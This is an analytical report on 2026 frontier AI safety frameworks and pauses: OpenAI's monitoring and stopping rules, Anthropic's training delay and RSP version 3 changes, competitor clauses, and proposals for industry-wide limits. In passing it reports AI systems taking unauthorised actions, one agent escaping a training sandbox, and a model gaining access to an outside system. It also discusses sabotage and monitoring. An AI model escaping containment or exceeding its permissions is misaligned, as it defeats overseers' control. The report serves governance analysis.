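The monitoring rule also contains a stopping condition. If the system raises a highest-priority alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity. This is more precise than the framework's rule on Critical models because it specifies a trigger, a deadline and the people responsible, although "expected to pause" is a little softer than "must pause".

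OpenAI says it will revise the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release. It promised only an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current text, although eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the company as "rewriting the whole thing".

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, was the clearest sign of what a new version might contain. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

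*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the accompanying guidelines. A member of another team would write a dissenting report on each safety case, and each of the senior leaders reviewing the case could veto the run. A newly discovered problem that undermined the safety case would trigger a plan to pause every run that relied on it. The article presents these as OpenAI's requirements, but OpenAI introduces them as "initial guidelines" that it thinks should form part of a safety case. Although the article also reports that OpenAI was already applying them internally, they are best classified as recommendations until OpenAI adopts them in firmer words.

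Such a rule would address the main weakness in the Astra case. If OpenAI had needed a written argument before continuing a run, it would have had to decide what counted as a safe training environment before restarting, and an auditor could later have compared the argument with what happened. The rule would not guarantee a strict standard, because OpenAI would still write and approve the argument.

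### Anthropic's steps of 30 November

According to Nolan, Anthropic had already stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

The company took further steps in the autumn, without a new incident to prompt them. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November. There were three main ones:

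- **Training:** Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- **Release:** it paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- **Internal use:** as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic would use the pause mainly to improve the protection of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects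 such as alignment. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, Anthropic will extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January.

As a stopping condition, Anthropic's training delay has some parts that OpenAI's framework lacks: a minimum length, a stated purpose and a definite piece of work that it applies to. But Anthropic hasn't published the higher standard it wants to reach, so outsiders won't know in January whether it restarted because it had met the standard or because it had waited long enough.

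The 14-day wait is more precise. Anthropic firmly states that it "will not" use the model for such research, and the wait lasts a fixed time after training. The blogger Manton Reece, who quotes the passage in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), thinks it would help prevent a runaway loop in which each model immediately starts improving the next. Anthropic would still have to define which models count as advancing the frontier, when training ends, and which research counts as improving capabilities. Companies often refine a model in several rounds, and an engineer who uses a new model to fix a slow piece of training code might be doing capabilities research or routine maintenance.

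### Whether Anthropic's framework required any of this

Amodei calls the steps "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to formalise them over time. The text of the Responsible Scaling Policy supports this description, although the pause on releases comes closer to an existing promise than the other two steps do.

Anthropic promises to delay only "highly capable" models, which it defines by their effect on AI research, and it made no finding that the model it was about to train met that definition. Amodei also wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor without human involvement. That is a more demanding test than the framework's, but his statement suggests that he doesn't think AI research is close to being fully automated.

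The competitor conditions would probably have kept a delay from being mandatory anyway, since Amodei describes American AI companies as rarely more than a few months apart. With rivals that close, and without strong evidence that they had contained the risk, Anthropic would only have had to "strongly consider" pausing.

It is less clear whether the framework required the pause on releases, because Anthropic does promise protections against misuse, including filters, for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. If a new model's filters fell short, holding the model back would be an obvious way to keep that promise. But the framework doesn't state that a release must wait, and Anthropic chose to hold back new frontier models in general. The framework also has no waiting period for internal research.

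Amodei adds another stopping condition in the essay. He believes companies can build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition is broader than anything in the framework, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, and Amodei doesn't describe the evidence that would change their minds.

### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated how long Anthropic's steps would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate for the six-week training delay was 2 to 3 days, according to *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the group's forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect.

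On this estimate, Anthropic makes up more than nine-tenths of the six-week (42-day) delay, probably because it postponed one training run without stopping its research. Staff can keep developing better methods and running smaller experiments, and the model they start training in January can benefit from that work.

Lifland expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, if companies keep to it for as long as AI is rapidly speeding up AI research. He predicts it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A short wait can achieve more than a longer single delay because it applies to every new model, and delaying one improvement also delays those that build on it. These estimates come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, so the ranking of the two measures is more useful than the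 exact number of days.

Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" is compatible with Lifland's estimate. Amodei is considering how far the delay could set Anthropic back against rivals that are only months behind or ahead, while Lifland is estimating how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Neither figure measures Anthropic's main claimed benefit, a better-protected and better-aligned model. If 100 more people make real progress on that in six weeks, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postponed dangerous capabilities by no more than a weekend. Anthropic would need to publish what those people achieved for others to judge whether it was.

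In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is sceptical of the broader strategy. He grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also argues that Anthropic's example leads other companies to race faster as well as to adopt better practices, and that these practices are still "woefully inadequate". A six-week delay doesn't refute his argument, because Anthropic still intends to train the more capable model.

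### Required and chosen pauses

The next table separates what the frameworks required from what the companies chose.

| Step | Required by the framework? | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning | No, except perhaps for Astra | OpenAI's own judgement |
| OpenAI's pause on Astra work that failed new controls | Largely, once Astra might be Critical | Moving the work to systems that meet the controls |
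| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | Arguably, because the run was for future versions of Astra | New requirements, in place by 28 August |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra's hacking functions | Adequate safeguards were required, but OpenAI chose this one | OpenAI's confidence that wider access is safe |
| Anthropic's summer training pause | No | Anthropic's own judgement |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No | Satisfactory progress, in January at the earliest |
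| Anthropic's pause on general releases | No, though it promises misuse protections | Better misuse filters |
| Anthropic's wait before capabilities research | No | The passing of 14 days |

Most of these pauses were wholly or partly voluntary, which suggests that companies will sometimes stop even when no rule forces them to. Voluntary pauses can also cover dangers that the rules missed. OpenAI's framework ties its halts to capability levels, and OpenAI had not rated any of the models involved in the July breach as Critical. If a company underestimates a model, it will also fail to apply any rule that depends on that estimate. Frameworks could address this by adding a second trigger based on events, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to an outside system. Both companies acted in the summer as if they had such a rule, so they would give up little by writing it down.

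Voluntary pauses are less useful for predicting what a company will do next. Both companies' summer pauses followed embarrassing incidents. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary, and some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result, Nolan reported. A company might be less willing to pause over a danger that only its own staff had noticed.

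It is also unclear how much the pauses hurt the companies. OpenAI says its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its stock market debut, and its shares rose after the announcement (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to other news. Even if investors did reward a six-week delay, that reveals little about whether Anthropic would accept a six-month delay that they disliked.

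A written requirement is most valuable in that harder case, but the Astra case suggests it has to be specific. OpenAI had a rule for Critical models and largely followed it, yet outsiders can't tell whether the rule ever required the company to stop.

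## How frameworks treat costly precautions when rivals do not take them

In September 2026, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, this time because an AI agent had escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to less careful rivals, and a rival's model may pose the same danger anyway. Several frameworks therefore let a company relax a precaution if its rivals don't take it.

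### What different precautions cost

Precautions also differ in how much good they do when only one company takes them.

| Precaution | Main cost | Does it help if rivals don't do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and alignment research | Skilled staff who could be improving models | Yes, for the company's own models |
| Monitoring models during training | Computing power | Yes, against harm the company's own models cause |
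| Refusing dangerous requests | Users, including legitimate ones | Partly, since an attacker can try another model |
| Delaying training or release | Revenue and the company's lead | Little, if a rival soon has a similar model |
| Protecting weights against states | Money and slower research | Little, if a spy can steal an equally good model elsewhere |

Companies publish few figures on the burden of these precautions. One exception is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the activity being monitored. The effect of refusals is especially hard to measure because a company rarely learns where a refused user went next. In one of the few documented cases, Hugging Face's defenders turned to a Chinese model after Anthropic's model refused to help them.

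The first two precautions in the table are the easiest to justify when rivals do not take them. If a company's model might break out of a test, monitoring lowers that risk whatever rivals do. The company can fairly object that competition makes such a precaution burdensome, but it has little reason to call it pointless. The argument that a precaution is useless unless rivals also take it applies mainly to the last three.

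### RAND's security levels

Protection against attacks by states is the usual example of a precaution that one company can hardly afford alone. Google's recommended security levels are based on a RAND scale, published in 2024, that ranks defences by the strongest attacker they would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker making an opportunistic attempt | Up to $10,000 |
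| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a standard operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top state agency on one of its highest priorities | Up to $1 billion |

An attacker at RAND's Level 5 has a hundred times the budget of one at Level 4, and may also have years to prepare and the legal powers of a state. To resist such an attacker, a company would have to isolate the model weights from ordinary networks, cut the number of people and programs that can reach them, and use only hardware it can trust. These measures slow down researchers, who need the weights for their daily work. RAND concluded that Level 5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Google's recommendations go no higher than Level 4.

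An example with invented numbers shows why the benefit also depends on other companies. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and a foreign agency tries to steal each one. Each attempt has a 20% chance of success against ordinary security and 1% against very strong security. If all five companies have ordinary security, the chance that the agency gets at least one model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If one company pays for very strong security, the chance falls only to 59%. If all five pay, it falls to 5%.

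The example assumes that the models are interchangeable, which isn't true when one company is well ahead. If no rival has a comparable model, thieves can't steal an equivalent elsewhere, so the leader's security provides nearly all of its benefit even if rivals don't improve theirs. The leader therefore has the weakest excuse for waiting until others act, at least while its lead lasts.

### The clauses that soften a rule

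OpenAI has the most explicit competitor clause of the three companies compared here. If it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust" the safeguards it requires for that type of capability. It may do so only if it judges that the change does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

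The same document contains a second, less obvious route to weaker safeguards. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including what is publicly known about rivals' safeguards. A careless rival raises that baseline, which could make weaker safeguards at OpenAI look sufficient. The competitor clause's conditions don't apply to this route. OpenAI would normally publish its reasons for a major deployment, but it wouldn't have to say that it had lowered a requirement.

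Google writes that "certain mitigations" have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own use of them would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google doesn't list these mitigations, and the statement doesn't relax any rule, but it prepares the reader for the two operative provisions that follow.

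Google's framework lets it consider other publicly available models when judging whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also find its security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, even when it falls short of the recommended level. OpenAI's clause is stricter because it requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's, while Google only has to match other developers.

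Google leaves other companies' models out of its criteria for deployment safeguards on models that could automate AI research. This is sensible because a model that acts against its developer's wishes adds risk even if many other models do the same. Google's security provision does not rule out comparisons with other companies, so Google could accept weaker protection for a model that automates AI research because its rivals' protection was equally weak.

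Meta's former framework applied its strictest measures only to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model could already enable the same scenario, Meta's model would not cross the threshold, however dangerous it was. The measures would not apply, and Meta would not need to make an exception. Meta's April 2026 test, whether a model would contribute substantially to such a scenario, largely removes this problem.

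| Provision | What rivals must do | What can weaken | Limits on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's competitor clause | Release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Required safeguards | No meaningful rise in overall risk; a public statement; stay above the rival |
| OpenAI's ordinary review | Raise the baseline risk | The finding that safeguards are sufficient | None specific to competition |
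| Google on misuse | Offer similar models with few safeguards | The finding on residual risk | None specific to competition |
| Google on security | Protect similar models less than Google recommends | The level of security | Match the others |
| Meta until April 2026 | Make the same scenario possible | Whether the strictest measures applied | None needed |

Anthropic also has competitor provisions, which apply to delaying its most capable models.

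### The marginal-risk argument

All these provisions rest on the same idea, that a company should count only the risk its model adds to what already exists. Suppose there are five companies, and each adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk of a disaster if its model is unprotected, or 0.05 points if it is protected. These figures are invented. With no protection the total is 2.5 points, and with full protection it is 0.25. (Adding the risks slightly overstates the total when they are independent, but the difference is negligible at this size.)

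Each of the five companies can truthfully call its share small. The total falls by 18%, from 2.5 to 2.05, if only one company protects its model, but by 90% if all five do.

Suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion, of which each company would bear $100 billion, and protection costs each company $1 billion a year. A company that protects its model lowers the yearly risk by 0.45 percentage points. This saves the company an expected $450 million of its own losses, less than half of what it spends. If all five companies protect their models, the risk falls by 2.25 percentage points, and each saves an expected $2.25 billion for the $1 billion it spends. Each company would therefore benefit from a rule requiring all five to protect their models, even though it would expect to lose money by protecting its model alone.

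The comparison with rivals is sounder when attackers can substitute one model for another. If a single group of attackers will use whichever model helps them, and one unprotected model gives them everything they need, the risk is 0.5 points whether one company or all five leave their models unprotected. A company that adds strict filters while a rival's model remains unprotected therefore annoys its users without reducing the risk.

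However, if all five models are unprotected, each company can correctly say that protecting its own would make no difference because the other four would remain unprotected, yet together the companies are responsible for nearly all the risk. The argument therefore justifies relaxing a precaution only if the dangerous help will stay available whatever the companies do. Information in a textbook meets that test, as does a model whose weights people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies. A rival's hosted chatbot does not meet it, because the rival could still add filters.

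The company also has to show that the alternative is equally useful to the attacker. A rival's model may have similar benchmark scores but be worse at correcting laboratory mistakes, or harder for a novice to set up. There will often be little public evidence on such differences, especially if the rival has published no tests.

When each company measures its added risk against the current total, a series of seemingly small steps can add up to a collective decline in safety. Suppose the risks from five companies add up, with one unprotected company contributing 0.5 points and four protected companies contributing 0.05 each, for a total of 0.7. One of the four then relaxes its safeguards until its model contributes 0.4 points, which is still "more protective" than the unprotected company. The total rises by 50%, to 1.05. If the other three do the same in turn, they raise the total by 33%, 25%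 and 20%. The percentages shrink because the baseline grows, although each company adds the same 0.35 points, and the total triples to 2.1.

OpenAI's first condition should block even the first of these steps, because a 50% increase is surely meaningful. But the framework doesn't define "meaningfully" with a number, and a company could describe the same step as an increase of only 0.35 percentage points. A fixed baseline would help. OpenAI already uses one for capability thresholds, where it compares its models with the tools of 2021, but its review of safeguards uses whatever rivals are doing now as the baseline.

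### Objections to OpenAI's clause

Goldman and Kahn collected reactions to the April 2025 framework. Some critics objected to a shorter version of the clause, which said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the line as a sign that nothing the companies say about safety is "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governs their decisions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, commenting on the update more broadly, worried that companies might give risks less priority just as their models come closer to posing them.

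In the clause itself, OpenAI defends its position by arguing that a careless rival could raise the risk to the world and so limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. It also says it would stay more protective than the rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

The full clause is therefore better than the short version the critics attacked. Its required public statement is particularly useful, because a company with no competitor clause could relax its safeguards quietly and describe the result as sufficient. But the promise to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's is weak protection, because the less careful the rival is, the further OpenAI could lower its own safeguards without breaking the promise. Marcus is right that the clause gives competitors some influence over what OpenAI requires, even though OpenAI still makes the decision.

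OpenAI's leaders have since spoken against the principle behind the clause. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said at a conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, and Pachocki has said the same, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The clause was still in the published framework in early December. OpenAI is revising that document, so it could easily remove the clause or limit it to irreversible harms.

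### Proposals to bind every developer

If all developers had to take the same precautions, none would need an exception for when rivals are careless. Many employees of frontier AI companies want something like this, and 1,386 have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter asking for US government help. The letter says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

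#### Amodei's proposals

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) sets out three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Banks sometimes have government supervisors placed among their staff in a similar way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

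Anthropic committed to taking the first step on its own and has begun working with such evaluators. The second step requires other companies to take part, and Amodei warned that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and require government support. The difficulty is competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that both real and perceived uncertainty about these laws discourages AI companies from working together on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. A law requiring the pause would avoid much of this problem because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a private deal.

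In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement
- pacing the frontier of AI as a whole

The speed limit gives a rare measure of how much competition matters. Anthropic currently waits 14 days before it uses a new model for capabilities research. Its chief executive, Amodei, proposes that the law require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That is at least four times as long as Anthropic waits on its own. Competition may not explain the whole gap, because Anthropic calls its shorter wait an experiment.

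Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law. In the example above, a company that had to pay for the whole $1 trillion disaster would save an expected $4.5 billion by spending $1 billion on protection, so it would protect its model whatever its rivals did. But no company could pay $1 trillion, and victims may be unable to prove whose model the attackers used. Mowshowitz supports keeping liability but agrees with Amodei that it isn't enough on its own.

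#### OpenAI's shared thresholds

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's November essay, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Under the two principles Constantin describes, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

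OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Stanciuc reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Standard perplexity can't go below 1, so these figures are presumably its logarithm or a related measure.

A shared score would make the companies' progress easier to compare, provided they all used the same texts and none had trained on them. It would be a poor trigger by itself, because predicting text well is a general ability and two models with the same score could differ greatly at hacking. Companies also improve models after pretraining, through reinforcement learning and better tools, which can add dangerous abilities without a matching change in the score. Pachocki allows for this by proposing limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". He also wants companies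 to agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims.

More importantly, OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit. OpenAI is therefore asking other companies to accept a kind of rule without telling them what they would have to give up. Amodei's 60 to 90 days is much easier to debate because it is a specific figure.

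### Would shared rules favour the largest companies?

Some critics suspect that the companies asking for rules would benefit from them. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, charges that Amodei's "doomsday fears conveniently crush his competition" and asks readers to remember how much he has at stake in the AI race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation and agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the leading company set the pace for everyone.

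The charge is plausible for rules with a fixed cost. If audits and embedded evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25% of it on them, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 50%. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by applying the rules only to models above a certain level of capability, which few small companies can afford to train. The rules could still discourage a small company that was close to catching up.

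Rules that apply to every company can still affect the leader's advantage differently. If every company has to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, the leader keeps roughly the same lead, but if they all have to stop at the same level of capability, the leader gets there first and waits while the others catch up. OpenAI's thresholds could therefore hurt the leader more than Amodei's speed limit would, unless the leader found it easier to prove that its safeguards were good enough to continue. Who judges that proof therefore matters, and a panel of the leading companies would deserve more suspicion than an independent regulator.

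A company's interest in a rule doesn't show that the rule is bad. In the five-company example, every company gained from being bound, and so did everyone else. The best way to meet Karpf's objection is to give the public and smaller developers a say in the rules and to publish the evidence for each limit.

Amodei thinks competition can also promote safety. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" probably works best for precautions that recruits can see and rivals can copy cheaply. It is less likely to persuade a company to spend heavily on protection against foreign spies, which recruits can't easily judge and which slows their own work.

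The proposals also face political difficulties. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" for them outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thought their prospects might improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January, although the White House could still resist.

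Even a strict American law would leave out developers abroad. If it bound four of the five companies in the example, the total risk would fall from 2.5 points to 0.7, with 0.5 of that coming from the unbound company. Lifland argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so international coordination is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree about how long safety work will take. If an extra year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, a domestic rule could achieve a lot before foreign rivals catch up.

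## Anthropic's 2026 change from requirements to recommendations

Anthropic rewrote its whole safety framework in February 2026, mainly because it no longer wanted to promise the most demanding precautions regardless of what its rivals did. Until then, it had promised to hold back any model it couldn't make safe enough. It now promises a smaller set of protections regardless of what other companies do, and recommends stricter ones for the industry. Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its central promise, while the company says it is being open about what one company can achieve.

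### What versions 1 and 2 required

Version 1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for the relevant level (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it understood the dangers better.

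Anthropic kept the promise in version 2.0 (October 2024), but began to use "ASL" only for a set of safeguards and defined separate capability thresholds for when a model needed them. In version 2.1 (March 2025) it set two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. If a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

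Both versions had an exception for careless rivals. GovAI explains that version 1 limited it to an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2 extended it to any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that put the world at serious risk. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the danger. In return, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

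Anthropic also relaxed some details just before they would have mattered. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, had pointed to a commitment in version 1 to work out, by the time the company reached ASL-3, what would halt scaling beyond that level. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests one level ahead, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. In May, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Its reason for this change, made in version 2.2 on 14 May, was that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than through stolen weights.

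### The parts of version 3.0

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Its main table covers four dangers: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. For each danger, one column gives Anthropic's own plan and another gives its recommendations for every frontier developer.

Anthropic's plans for itself and its recommendations for the industry differ most for novel weapons. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on early detection and response. Its much stricter recommendation for the industry is that developers should be able to argue convincingly that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to bypass the safeguards or exploit stolen weights, which would probably require security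 close to RAND Security Level 4. If a model could help create novel weapons, Anthropic could therefore release it with weaker protections than it thinks the world needs. Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its industry recommendations for known weapons and sabotage, and it states no such expectation for novel weapons.

The goals in the *Frontier Safety Roadmap* cover security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it.

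Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must set out its evidence about the models, the safeguards in place, the remaining risk and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If that comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, as well as from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. In that case, Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. These duties replace the ones attached to the old exception.

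Risk Reports also create a softer requirement, because Anthropic must either keep to the safeguards as it described them in a report or disclose noteworthy changes.

External review is mandatory only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers see a nearly complete version, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and publish their criticisms. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

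Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay highly capable models in two cases. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its rivals with such models can make that argument, it must delay until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk. At any level of capability, if a rival adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

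Neither duty to delay applies in a close race where at least one company lacks strong safeguards. Anthropic thinks this is also when one company pausing alone would do the most harm.

### Where the old requirements went

| Requirement in version 1 or 2 | Treatment in version 3.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if the necessary safeguards aren't ready | A duty to delay remains only in the two situations in Appendix A | Dropped as a general rule |
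| ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological risks | Anthropic will "maintain or improve" them whatever rivals do | Kept |
| ASL-4 security, roughly RAND Security Level 4 | Moved to the industry column, with some exploratory security work in the Roadmap | Recommendation, with related goals |
| Affirmative case at AI R&D-4 | Threshold removed; the industry column asks for a "strong argument" at the higher research threshold | Recommendation |
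| Radiological and nuclear thresholds | Removed without explanation | Dropped |
| Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Absorbed into regular Risk Reports | Kept in a broader form |
| Responsible Scaling Officer, reporting channel for staff, yearly outside check of procedures | Little changed | Kept |
| Exception for careless rivals | Replaced by Appendix A and extra duties in Risk Reports | Rewritten |

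Anthropic changed the starting point for future protections but, as GovAI points out, lowered none of its existing ones. It used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 at an awkward time, just as it was becoming hard to say that the rule didn't apply. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but added that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. To its credit, Anthropic still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised a few months before, and so did much of the work that the rule was meant to ensure.

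### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in the next five months. Version 3.4 was still current in early December.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified that the research threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity; stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
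| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for novel weapons; adjusted the rules for analysing single models between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the research threshold again; changed who sees unredacted reports and what Anthropic must disclose about redactions |

The check added in version 3.2 is the firmest of the new ones because it lets a body other than management demand a review before any model counts as highly capable.

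Version 3.3 lowered the level of damage in the weapons threshold but raised the level of capability. Originally a model had to help a team cause damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and now comparable damage is enough. However, where the model once had to "significantly help," it must now be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that made such a team somewhat faster might have met the old definition but not the new one.

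In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, but reduced guaranteed access to the full text from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It explained that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is a fair security concern, but the policy relies on employees who see the full text to object if the public version hides something important.

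### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic thinks the old policy succeeded in some ways. Meeting the ASL-3 standard led the company to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous content. Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging other companies to adopt safety frameworks and with informing early AI laws.

The thresholds worked less well. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing one would give other companies and governments a clear reason to act, but it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as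 a precaution, but it couldn't use such uncertain evidence to persuade anyone else.

Governments also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and it concluded that it might be unable to meet the higher safety levels on its own. It decided against defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make them easy to meet, because it thought this would defeat their purpose.

The weakest part of this explanation is its example of an impossible safeguard. Anthropic cites RAND's finding about Security Level 5, but the level it moved to the industry column is roughly Level 4. Anthropic needed to explain what Level 4 would cost and how long it would take to reach.

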